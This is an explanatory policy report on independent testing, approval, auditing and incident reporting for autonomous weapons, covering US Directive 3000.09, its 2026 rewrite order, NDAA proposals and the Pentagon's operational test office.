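# Independent Testing, Auditing and Incident Reporting for Autonomous Weapons

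## What independent oversight of an autonomous weapon consists of

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator once someone has activated it. Armed forces have had such weapons since at least the early 1990s, and some newer designs reportedly use AI to recognise what they attack. The state that fields an autonomous weapon usually also tests it, approves it and investigates its failures. Independent oversight means that people outside the weapon's programme and chain of command do some of that work. They test the weapon, audit the organisation that runs it, receive reports of faults, and establish who is accountable when the weapon kills the wrong people. An audit uses records, interviews and samples to check whether the organisation followed its own rules.

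### Degrees of autonomy

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, notes that states have not agreed on a definition of these weapons. Much of the vocabulary in the debate comes from a US Department of Defense policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Its categories depend on what the operator does, and hardly at all on how sophisticated the machine is. The definition of an autonomous weapon above is essentially the directive's. The 2012 version used "human operator" where the current one uses only "operator", a change that Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, although the glossary still defines an operator as a person.

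The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, is the standard example. A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. IAI's *HARPY* (2025), the manufacturer's brochure, describes the Harpy as a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" that searches for enemy radars, identifies them and destroys them. The person who launches it has chosen the kind of target, but the munition selects the individual radar.

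A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. Examples include "fire and forget" guided missiles and the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, operators largely piloted earlier versions of the Switchblade and gave up control only for the final dive, when the guidance system could keep pursuing the chosen target even if the data link failed.

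Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous under the directive depends largely on the phrase "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a model of tank is not, because a model is a general class. By the same reasoning, "enemy radars" is a class, so the Harpy, which attacks them, counts as autonomous. The distinction is harder to apply in the field. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive does not settle whether the swarm can then hunt them one at a time and still count as semi-autonomous.

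Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons that select targets and fire by themselves while a person watches and can call off the attack. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that US warships carry as a last defence against missiles, can work this way. According to National Security Journal, it fires 4,500 rounds a minute and once opened fire on a friendly American jet. A supervisor's ability to stop such a gun depends on how many seconds they have to intervene.

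Specialists often describe the same scheme by the human's position relative to a decision "loop". The human is in the loop for semi-autonomous weapons, on the loop for supervised autonomous weapons, and out of the loop for unsupervised ones.

AI decision support is something else again: software that finds, ranks or proposes targets for humans who then decide. Project Ploughshares' *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, from a Canadian peace research group, names two such tools, "Lavender" and "Gospel", both reportedly used in Gaza. Even within this category the jobs differ, and *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) treats the processing of intelligence separately from the nomination of targets. Diplomats mostly discussed autonomous weapons until 2023, when, by SIPRI's account, the conversation began to take in other military uses of AI. (SIPRI is a peace research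 institute in Stockholm.)

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. The argument has some merit, since a wrong entry on a target list can kill as surely as a missile that locks onto the wrong target. But checking an autonomous weapon means studying what it does after activation, while checking decision-support software means studying the target list and how closely the people approving it examined it. The Pentagon directive covers only weapons, so a review based on it can miss targeting software altogether.

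### The same machine in two categories

Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on how it is used as well as how it is built. Anduril, an American defence company, makes the Altius 600 and 700 drones, which can carry out a whole mission by themselves. The company has marketed them with an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive described a stricter arrangement in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security. He said that when an Altius finds a possible target, an operator must still decide whether to attack. Users therefore reportedly run a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. This seems to be common. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022), by Stop Killer Robots, a campaign that wants a treaty on such weapons, notes reports that many loitering munitions need an operator's approval before each strike. Sometimes the manufacturer offers a choice, as on Palladyne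 AI's sales page *Mini HARPY*, which advertises both a "fully autonomous" capability and one with a man in the loop.

In Libya, this ambiguity led to an unresolved dispute. A 2021 United Nations report raised the possibility that forces there had used autonomous weapons, including the Kargu-2, a drone from the Turkish firm STM. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted alone, because they reportedly attacked convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to any operator. STM disputes this and states that a human operator carries out the drone's strikes.

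Resolving such a dispute requires knowing which mode the crew chose, what their orders allowed and whether they could still reach the drone in flight. An overseer cannot learn all this from the hardware alone, and so also needs the operating rules and the mission logs. A commander can also move a weapon from one category to another by changing an order, with no change to the code.

### Seven functions

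A full regime of oversight has seven jobs to do: test the weapon, authorise it, record and monitor its use, report faults, investigate them, correct them, and hold people to account. They fall at different points in a weapon's life. A convenient map of that life comes from the AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit that researchers at the University of Southern Denmark compiled with 49 specialists from all regions of the world. It uses nine stages, which it takes from a research group of the IEEE Standards Association, an engineering standards body:

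1. Setting aims and limits, before any development
2. Research and design
3. Buying the system
4. Testing it and checking it against its requirements
5. Training people and fitting the system to them
6. Weighing the politics and strategy of using it
7. Command of the wider operation
8. Use by units in combat
9. Review, after which the system is used again, changed or retired

The stages can overlap or recur. The toolkit is about human agency rather than oversight, so assigning the seven functions below to its stages is this report's adaptation.

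| Function | What it produces | Who needs it | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Evidence of how the weapon performs and how it fails | Officials deciding whether to field it | 4, and again after significant changes |
| Authorise | A signed decision with limits on use | Commanders, who must stay within the limits | Before 2, and again before 7 |
| Record and monitor | Logs of what the weapon and its operators did | Investigators and engineers | Engineers build it in at 2; it runs through 7 and 8 |
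| Report faults | Accounts of incidents and near misses | The maker, and other units with the same weapon | 7 and 8 |
| Investigate | A finding on what happened and why | Commanders, the maker, victims and their families | 9, often while the weapon remains in use |
| Correct | New software, training or rules, or withdrawal | Operators, and people near the weapon's targets | 9, leading back to 2, 4 and 5 |
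| Hold people to account | A judgment on named people and bodies | Victims, the public, future holders of the same posts | No stage of its own |

An incident here is an event in which a system caused unintended harm, failed, or behaved in an unintended way. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses are valuable because they are usually more common than harmful events, and people can learn from them without anyone being killed.

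Developers test an autonomous weapon while they build it. In operational testing, ordinary users operate the finished system under realistic combat conditions, which tends to expose different problems, such as an interface that confuses a tired crew. The AutoPractices Project says testers should examine how well people understand a system as well as whether it works technically. It also warns buyers against relying on existing test results alone, including those from allies.

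The later functions depend heavily on the earlier ones. If engineers leave out a recorder at stage 2, an investigator at stage 9 has only the crew's memories. The toolkit proposes something like the "black boxes" of civil aviation, though a network connection to remote storage could replace the physical device. For AI systems, it also proposes recording some trace of the system's reasoning, which requires a system whose reasoning people can interpret. If software gathers new data and retrains in the field, in what the toolkit calls "tiny AI lifecycles" at the point of use, the log also has to show which version was running, because it may not be the version that passed the test.

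Accountability fits the map worst. The toolkit touches on it in connection with records, since data from use can help trace who was responsible for a violation. But that data is only evidence. Accountability also requires that someone already had a stated duty and that some forum has the power to judge whether they met it. The principles NATO adopted in 2021 say that "clear human responsibility shall apply", which The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists alongside the corresponding American and British standards. People disagree about how to ensure this for a weapon that picks its own targets. Some philosophers argue that such a weapon can do wrong for which no human can fairly be held responsible, a problem known as the responsibility gap.

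### What makes a checker independent

In the toolkit's stage-by-stage list, independence appears by name only once, in a recommendation that testing include independent audits. The word needs some unpacking. Independence is a matter of degree, and four questions bring out most of it:

- Who appoints the checker, and who can dismiss them?
- Who pays?
- What may the checker see?
- What may the checker publish, or stop?

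An overseer can be strong in one respect and weak in another. A private laboratory is outside the armed forces, but it has a reason to be lenient if the manufacturer hires it and can take the next contract elsewhere. A government inspector with a protected post and budget may see everything but have to keep the findings secret. The power to publish findings is also separate from the power to stop a programme. A body that can only publish relies on somebody else to act. If a body can stop a programme but not publish, the public may never learn why it did so.

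The answers depend largely on where the checker works. Testers inside the programme know the weapon best and can fix problems quickly, but they work for the manager whose schedule a bad result would disrupt. A checker elsewhere in the defence ministry does not work for that manager but still answers to the same minister. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is in this position. Under the directive, the office approves the operational test plans for major programmes.

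Another branch of government has its own source of authority and money. The US Congress, for example, has required the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver of the directive's approval process and to report every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. However, a legislature is far removed from the testing and relies mostly on what the ministry reports to it.

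Overseers outside the state include United Nations experts, journalists and human rights groups. They are independent of the ministry and can publish what they like, but they lack access. In the Libyan case, a UN report could make an allegation public, but without the drone's logs no outsider can prove which mode it was in.

Overseers with more freedom from the programme tend to have less access to it, so moving every function as far outside as possible would be a mistake. Rapid correction probably has to happen close to the programme. The case for distance is much stronger when investigating a wrongful death, since the people under suspicion may include the programme's own leaders. Access can also be limited to insiders. The Department of Defense requires that the technology in these weapons be "auditable by" relevant personnel, who need not include anyone from outside.

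### Three difficulties peculiar to weapons

Other dangerous machines have outside inspectors, but secrecy is one obstacle to inspecting autonomous weapons in the same way. The Congressional Research Service notes that senior US defence officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country has developed lethal autonomous weapons or is developing them. An outsider can hardly audit a weapon whose existence is unconfirmed. Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic have urged the Pentagon to make its reviews of such weapons transparent. But an honest test report lists the conditions in which a weapon fails, and an enemy could exploit that information. Security clearances let outside checkers see the evidence, but the public still has to take their conclusions on trust.

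An autonomous weapon, unlike a car, faces an enemy who studies its sensors in order to defeat them. The directive's definition of failure includes jamming, decoys and spoofing (feeding a system false signals), and the directive calls for testing against "adaptive adversaries". Testers can only try the countermeasures they think of, and the enemy starts inventing new ones once the weapon is in use. Test results therefore become outdated, sometimes without any change to the weapon. The Department of Defense accordingly requires monitoring for changes in the operating environment that call for new tests, and proof before fielding that programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly. Quick corrections make independent oversight harder, because if an outside tester needs months for each version, the certificate may cover software that the troops no longer use.

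The last difficulty is that victims may be unable to report a weapon's faults. Civilian regulators learn much of what they know about faulty products from injured customers who complain or relatives who sue. People wrongly hit by a weapon usually live in another country, often one at war with the weapon's owner. They may have no court or office to turn to and no way to learn what hit them. If they die and nobody on the side that used the weapon counts them, the fault may never be recorded.

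The directive calls an engagement "unintended" when force hits people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. Identifying such an error requires information from the side using the weapon, which knows what the commander intended, and from people on the ground, who often know best who was hit. The directive also refers to reducing these errors to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The military sets that level without any say from the civilians who bear the risk.

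## The US approval review for autonomous weapons and the attempts to rewrite it in 2026

The US Department of Defense has had a written approval process for autonomous weapons since November 2012, when it issued Directive 3000.09. It revised the directive in January 2023, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision. By then Congress was trying to write parts of the process into law. The directive deals mainly with testing and authorising weapons, and has much less on reporting or investigating faults.

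The directive requires senior officials to give certain weapons an extra review, on top of the ordinary steps of military procurement, but it prohibits no type of weapon. Lawfare calls the belief that it is a ban a widespread misperception, inside the Defense Department as well as outside it. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 revision, also told reporters on the day of its release that the directive bans no type of weapon, and he called the new text "not a major policy change", according to the trade publication Breaking Defense (2023).

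### Which weapons need senior review

An autonomous weapon needs the review unless it falls into one of three exempt groups:

- operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship, vehicle or base against sudden or massed attack, and fire only at equipment
- operator-supervised weapons that defend an uncrewed vehicle or vessel, and fire only at equipment
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic means against equipment, such as jamming

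Semi-autonomous weapons skip the review too, provided they have no autonomous mode.

The Phalanx gun belongs to the first group, so it would need no senior review, even though it once fired on a friendly jet. The Harpy would need one if the United States bought it, because it searches for targets and selects them without human supervision. The Altius drones have an autonomous mode, although operators reportedly approve each strike. Under the directive, the need for review depends on what a weapon is designed to do, so ordering operators to approve each strike does not exempt the drones.

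A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle must also not start attacking targets that nobody selected if it loses contact with its operator. Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, shows how small a difference can decide whether a drone meets this condition. Just Security reports that operators chose the final target groups on their screens, but that each drone could carry on after losing its signal and could identify and rank targets by itself. An American drone of that kind would be exempt from the review only if its ranking stayed within the group its operator had chosen.

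The exemption for weapons that guard uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, told Breaking Defense that the exemption made a gun-carrying robot dog easier to develop, since a gun that protects the robot needs no senior review as long as it fires at equipment. That condition protects crews and bystanders less than it seems to, because a robot that fires at an approaching truck also endangers the driver and anyone nearby.

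### Two rounds of approval

A weapon that needs the review goes through it twice. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, lists the officials who must approve it each time. Before formal development, they are the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer. Before the weapon goes into use, the Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman must approve it again, along with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment.

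In the first round there may be no weapon yet, so the officials judge designs and plans. The design has to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon should be able to complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise break off or request more input from the operator. The officials also look for safeguards against failure and tampering, a plan for realistic tests that include an enemy's countermeasures, and a preliminary legal review. If the weapon uses AI, its developers need a plan for meeting the department's ethical principles, under which AI should be "responsible", "equitable", "traceable", "reliable" and "governable" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

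The second round requires test results showing that the weapon works reliably under realistic conditions and that its safeguards are in place. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see what state the weapon is in, and switch its functions on and off by a clear procedure. Training and doctrine must explain the limits of its autonomy, and lawyers must complete a full legal review. A weapon modified after approval needs another review only if the changes are substantial.

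Most of these requirements are specific enough to check, but "appropriate levels of human judgment", the standard that politicians and officials quote most, is not. The US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the phrase is deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, whom Basumallik and colleagues quote, says that it does not require manual control. A person can assess an area and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates alone. This flexibility is defensible, since a gun that intercepts missiles and a drone that hunts vehicles for an hour need different arrangements. But without a threshold to measure against, an auditor could establish only that officials had considered human judgment, not that they had got the level wrong.

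The 2023 revision also created a working group to advise the senior officials. Kallenborn thought the group was useful because the issues are technical and vary from weapon to weapon, but said much would depend on its members.

### The waiver

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the approving officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive one or both rounds of review. Under the directive, a waiver cannot remove the legal review, but the department can then field a weapon without senior officials checking its testing, controls and safeguards. Urgent need is likely to arise when a war has started and the enemy is adapting, which are poor conditions for trying out such a weapon.

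Congress has left the waiver in place but required more reporting on the process in three successive defence acts. The act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The next year's act added the annual reports on approvals and deployments. The act for fiscal year 2026 requires an unclassified written notice of each waiver within 30 days. The notice must describe the weapon and give the reason for the waiver and its expected duration, though the department can add a classified annex.

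Basumallik and colleagues point out that the department has to state how long it expects a waiver to last, but does not have to tell Congress when it extends one. A waiver from an earlier year may also be missing from the annual reports, so a temporary exception could continue for years without anyone in Congress noticing. They suggest requiring a notice for each extension and regular updates on waivers that have no end date.

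### What is publicly known about the reviews

The Pentagon has not published a list of the weapons it has reviewed, and the public does not know how many have passed, failed or received waivers. Reports and notices to Congress go to its committees, and even an unclassified notice becomes public only if someone releases it.

In July 2026, Just Security found no report that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but also no direct denial from the Pentagon that it had. Some projects could result in such a deployment, including Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis.

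NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official who cited the directive to support a claim that operators have always been "in the loop" when the military uses autonomous functions. The directive does not require this, and it allows for weapons such as the Phalanx, which can fire without anyone approving the target. The official may have meant only that a person always decides to switch the weapon on, which is a much weaker assurance. Outsiders cannot tell what the official meant because they have no approval decisions to read.

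The review is strong on two of the four questions about independence, access and the power to stop a weapon, and weak on the rest. The president nominates all the approving officials and the Senate confirms them, so they rank well above the manager of any single programme, but they work under a defence secretary who may be the person most eager to have the weapon. The department's own budget funds them, and two of the three under secretaries head the offices responsible for developing and buying weapons. They can see almost anything, including secret test results, although the service that wants the weapon produces much of the evidence. Any of them can block a weapon by withholding approval, unless the Deputy Secretary grants a waiver. They do not have to publish their decisions or reasons.

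The process therefore makes it hard for a carelessly run programme to win approval, but it offers much less protection when the department's leaders have decided to hurry.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on the use of AI in national security. It gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth 90 days, until the start of September, to update the directive, and required the department to review it every year afterwards. One stated reason is to adopt AI deliberately and in a way that respects the chain of command, while another, quoted by Sen. Ruben Gallego's office (2026), is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The memorandum does not specify which barriers are unnecessary, and a critic could reasonably fear that they include the testing requirements.

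In an AI strategy memo of 9 January, Hegseth had already written that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its makers intend. He also told the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, a demand central to the department's dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

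Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, sent Hegseth six questions and asked for answers by 26 June. They included how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops, and whether an enemy might cause an incident to turn a host country against American bases. Gallego also asked what would protect civilians in those countries, whether allies knew which autonomous weapons were on or crossing their territory, and what capacity for reducing civilian harm the department had given its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Hegseth's office had not replied when NOTUS spoke to Gallego the following week.

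By early December, three months after the deadline, no new version of the directive had become public, so it is not publicly known whether one exists or what it changes. The department published both earlier versions, but it is not required to publish this one promptly. The defence committees should know more than the public, since the department must brief them within 30 days of a change.

Human Rights Watch had called the existing 2023 text an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security problems of autonomous weapons. Senator Gallego worried that a hurried rewrite would shorten testing, remove safeguards or leave less room for human judgment, leading to friendly fire and civilian deaths. The senator also argued that going to war becomes easier once AI has taken people out of the decision to kill.

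Horowitz, who had left the Pentagon by then, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys, and that the 2023 version had been written to adapt to new technology. Republican Senator Mike Rounds had the opposite worry from Gallego's, that any policy on AI would be out of date within six months.

Horowitz has a point that the military itself wants reliable weapons. Soldiers work beside these weapons and suffer when they misfire, and a commander who distrusts a weapon will leave it switched off. But this argument answers some of Gallego's questions better than others. An army has a strong reason to prevent attacks on its own troops and a weaker one to prevent attacks on foreign civilians. It may never learn of those civilians' deaths, and they do not make the weapon less useful in battle. The military also wants new weapons before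 its enemies have them, and thorough testing takes time. No outsider can check how it weighs reliability against speed when the two conflict.

Horowitz did think Congress should write the human role in decisions about force into law. A Senate committee had just approved a bill that tried to do this.

### The Senate committee's bill

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act almost every year to set policy for the armed forces and authorise their spending. Because the act is so likely to pass, members attach measures to it that might fail alone. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June, five days after the president's memorandum.

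Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, traces most of the committee's language on autonomy to a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The committee's text also includes large parts of the U.S. Senate's *S. 4682* (2026), which Mark Kelly, another Democrat, introduced on 4 June. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, say Kelly's aim is to keep human authority over lethal force. The committee's Republican majority accepted the combined text. The committee also largely endorsed the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

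The bill would write the existing review into statute and add criteria for testing. At present, a defence secretary can rewrite or cancel the directive. Under the bill, removing the review would take another act of Congress, which matters because the department is under orders to rewrite the directive quickly. However, the bill does not directly address the waiver, and Basumallik and colleagues consider it unclear whether the waiver would survive. If it did, the Deputy Secretary would still control the most important exception to the review.

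Under the bill, personnel would still have to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and weapons would have to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". NOTUS notes that the bill does not specify what that judgment would look like. The responsibility requirement helps with accountability only if someone can identify the responsible people afterwards. The features that the committee wanted built into the weapons are more useful to testers, because they can check whether a weapon has them.

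The provision on means of intervention and termination would require that human operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its attack, and take manual control through a fail-safe mechanism. They would also need enough data to know what the weapon was doing. A strict reading would rule out weapons that work beyond the reach of any radio link, which are among those that armies most want because jamming is so common. Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia's V2U, a loitering munition in use since February 2025, can find and attack targets without an operator when the enemy blocks its signals. A looser reading might accept a timer or a geographical boundary that ends the attack automatically. How much the provision restricted such weapons would depend largely on which reading the Pentagon adopted.

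The bill would require the weapon to keep records of its "target selection data and logic". This may be the most valuable line in the bill for an investigator. In the Libyan dispute over the Kargu-2, such a record might have shown whether the drone or its operator picked the target. The data part is fairly simple: what the sensors detected, how the software classified it, and which version of the software was running. The logic is also simple for a munition that follows fixed rules about radar signals. It is much harder for an image-recognition system that has learned from examples, because the calculations that led it to label something a tank may mean little to a human reader. A munition also destroys itself when it hits its target, so the record is lost unless the weapon has already transmitted it, which it cannot do while jammed.

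The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to ensure that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, including against an enemy that adapts, although the administration had proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

The bill would set up an incident repository for data on system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The directive has no equivalent. Including near misses is important because if a drone locks onto an ambulance and then loses it, there is no victim or wreckage, and only the crew's knowledge and the log remain as evidence. Other units with the same drone could learn of the error from a shared repository before it happened to them. Over time, the data could also show whether a fault was a one-off or came with a particular software update.

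The repository's value would depend on people being willing to report to it. A crew that reports a near miss may be reporting its own mistake, and a programme manager who forwards the report may give critics a reason to delay the weapon. The repository would also omit any error that the military itself never noticed.

The Pentagon would have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its AI safety testing, according to NOTUS. Congress already receives reports on what the Pentagon has approved, deployed or exempted, and the new reports would describe what went wrong. Legislators would still depend on the Pentagon's account, but they could compare accounts from year to year and ask about weapons with recurring faults.

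The bill would also forbid using AI or autonomy in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal, made in a separate bill, to forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets.

### The House version

The House Armed Services Committee approved its own bill on 5 June. It covered many of the same subjects but would let the Pentagon decide most of the substance. The department would have a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, four times as long as the president had allowed.

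The House language is more definite than the Senate's in one respect, because it would require the updated policy to include procedures for identifying the human commanders or operators responsible for "authorizing, supervising, and terminating" the use of force. The Senate's "ultimate human responsibility" describes a capacity that the weapon must leave to people in general. Under the House language, the department would have to know which individuals are responsible, which is necessary for holding them accountable. The language does not say who would judge them or what would happen if they failed in their duty.

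The House bill also included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Many autonomous weapons use little or no AI, so a Harpy-like munition that follows fixed rules could fall outside such a programme. A rule about weapons, however, can miss targeting software. A military that wanted to learn from both kinds of system would need to collect reports on both.

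The fiscal 2026 act already covers some of that software. It requires the Pentagon to create a common framework for assessing the AI models it uses, and to assess its major systems by January 2028. But a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. A targeting tool used by a small headquarters staff could fall below that threshold and still affect thousands of lives.

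### A command for autonomous warfare

While Congress was working on the bill, Hegseth announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the services' scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials aim to nominate its commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working in an initial form by 1 October. A new command of this rank needs authority from Congress, but according to the memo, the secretary could delegate existing powers if no legislation came.

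The milestones Vincent describes cover careers, buying powers and the choice of commander, but not weapons review. Under the 2023 directive, the command's weapons would still need approval from the under secretaries and the Vice Chairman. But because the command's mission is to build and field uncrewed weapons quickly, it would be another powerful organisation pressing for approval.

The Senate committee had proposed something similar in June, a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. According to PolicyRisk's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a summary on a site that tracks legislation, the commander would have been the main operational test authority for robotic and autonomous systems. This has practical advantages, because the people who will fight with a weapon know what it needs to do. But the same officer would be responsible for both fielding and testing these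 weapons. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the bill, which relies on a test office outside the commands.

### The compromise text of December 2026

Negotiators from the two chambers released a compromise defence bill on 8 December. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) describes it as a product of the committee's June bill and the version the House passed on 22 July. The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) reports that it authorises $1.141 trillion. As of 9 December, both chambers still had to pass the bill and the president had to sign it before it could take effect.

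Some testing measures survived in the compromise, officially the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its contents list includes sections on deputy directors for the operational test office, the availability of that office's annual reports, an alternative route for testing certain programmes, autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels, and a "test and evaluation repository". An early draft from the House Armed Services Committee contained a section with the same name. That repository belongs to the Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center, which looks after test ranges and facilities, and is separate from the Senate's proposed repository of failures and near misses.

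It is unconfirmed whether the Senate's main provisions on autonomous weapons survived in the compromise. In the committee's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), section 1647 covered policy on autonomous weapons and section 1653 covered human oversight of the use of force. Both appeared late in the bill, among the measures on cyber operations and AI, so the testing sections of the compromise do not show whether they were kept. The committee's announcement does not describe individual provisions. The statutory review, the targeting records and the incident repository therefore remain proposals from June, and until the bill becomes law, the approval review rests on a directive that the Pentagon can change on its own.

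## The Pentagon's independent weapons tester

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation heads a small Pentagon office that judges whether new weapons work in the hands of ordinary troops. Its staff decide whether a planned trial is realistic enough, watch it, and report the results to the defence secretary and Congress, but they rarely run trials themselves. The office is the closest thing the United States has to an independent tester of autonomous weapons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut just over half its staff.

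### Why Congress wanted an outside check

Congress created the office in 1983 because it no longer trusted the armed services to judge their own weapons. The services were testing inadequately, and legislators were not getting the information they needed, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee. Senator William Roth, a Republican, described the prevailing attitude as "Buy it now, Band-Aid it later". Missiles, for example, were tested against dummy targets that did not resemble Soviet jets, according to the article *Test subject*. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO, cites the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed embarrassingly in tests.

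The Senate approved the new office by 91 votes to 5. In 1986, after a scandal over unrealistic tests of the Bradley armoured vehicle, Congress added live-fire testing, in which testers fire real munitions at equipment to see how it and its crew would fare.

Federal law gives the director several protections. The president appoints a civilian to the post and the Senate confirms the choice. Only the president can dismiss the director, and must tell Congress why. The director can give views directly to the defence secretary without anyone else's approval, has a right to see test records from across the department, and has no responsibility for developing weapons. The office also has its own line in the defence budget, but the department proposes the amount, and in practice the defence secretary has been able to decide how many people work there.

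### From plan to report

Planning for a test often starts years before the trial. The programme's managers and testers from the service that wants the weapon write a plan stating what the weapon must do, how they will measure that, and how many weapons and targets they need. The director's "action officers", each of whom follows particular programmes, check the plan for gaps. For a major programme, operational testing cannot start until the director has approved the plan, including its funding, in writing.

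The service's own test agency then runs the trial. For a loitering munition, an ordinary platoon might launch it over a range scattered with real vehicles, decoys, burnt-out wrecks and a civilian truck, while another unit plays the enemy and jams the signals. The law largely bars the manufacturer's employees from this stage, since they will not be there to help in a war. Testers record what the munition detected, how it classified each object, what it attacked, and what the platoon thought the munition was doing.

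The director's staff analyse the data and write their own report. The report must state whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. "Suitable" includes reliability, maintenance and whether tired people can use the weapon. The defence secretary and the defence committees in Congress must receive the report before a major programme moves from a small initial production run to full production.

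The director cannot block the purchase of a weapon, and a bad report does not guarantee that its faults will be fixed. Testers had seen faults in the Patriot air defence system that were still uncorrected when it shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

A larger gap for autonomous weapons is that these guarantees are firmest for major programmes, which are the most expensive, while many drones are cheap. The Pentagon can also buy new weapons through a fast route called the middle tier of acquisition, intended to take no more than five years. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on that route in February 2026. Action officers told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that the services could use the route to avoid some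 operational and live-fire testing. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) records this as a concern but does not establish that any service has done it. Even so, whether a drone is independently tested can depend on how the Pentagon buys it.

### Software that has learned

Before the cuts, the office had begun to prepare for weapons with AI. Its 2022 strategy made testing weapons that change over time one of its main aims. In December 2024 the Pentagon issued Manual 5000.101, on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and a companion on checking the simulations that testers use. These give testers procedures to follow, but whatever the procedure, testers learn less about untried situations from a trial of learned software than from a trial of most other machines.

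Whether a munition recognises a tank might depend on ten factors, including distance, angle, light, weather, camouflage, jamming and what is parked nearby. If each factor has only five possible settings, there are 5^10, or nearly ten million, combinations. Sixty trials would sample about one in 160,000 of them.

With older software, testers can often avoid this problem by reading the rules. If a munition attacks any radar transmitting above a certain frequency, they can try signals just above and just below it and be fairly confident about the rest. Image-recognition software has no such threshold, and it can give different labels to two pictures that look the same to a person.

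Software updates also make testing harder. Suppose the munition fails to recognize tanks in snow, so engineers retrain it on winter pictures. The retraining may also change how the software labels a bus, so results from the old version are weaker evidence about the new one, even though the airframe and warhead are identical. Replaying a stored set of test cases after each update will catch old mistakes that return, but not new ones that no stored case covers. If a team tunes its software against the same cases for long enough, it can end up with a weapon that is good mainly at passing them.

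Enemies also look for failures on purpose. A paint pattern that confuses the software might turn up in one trial in 10,000 on a test range, but once an enemy discovers it, every tank may carry it.

### How many clean trials are enough

Even if the software never changed and no enemy interfered, proving that serious failures are rare would take an enormous number of trials.

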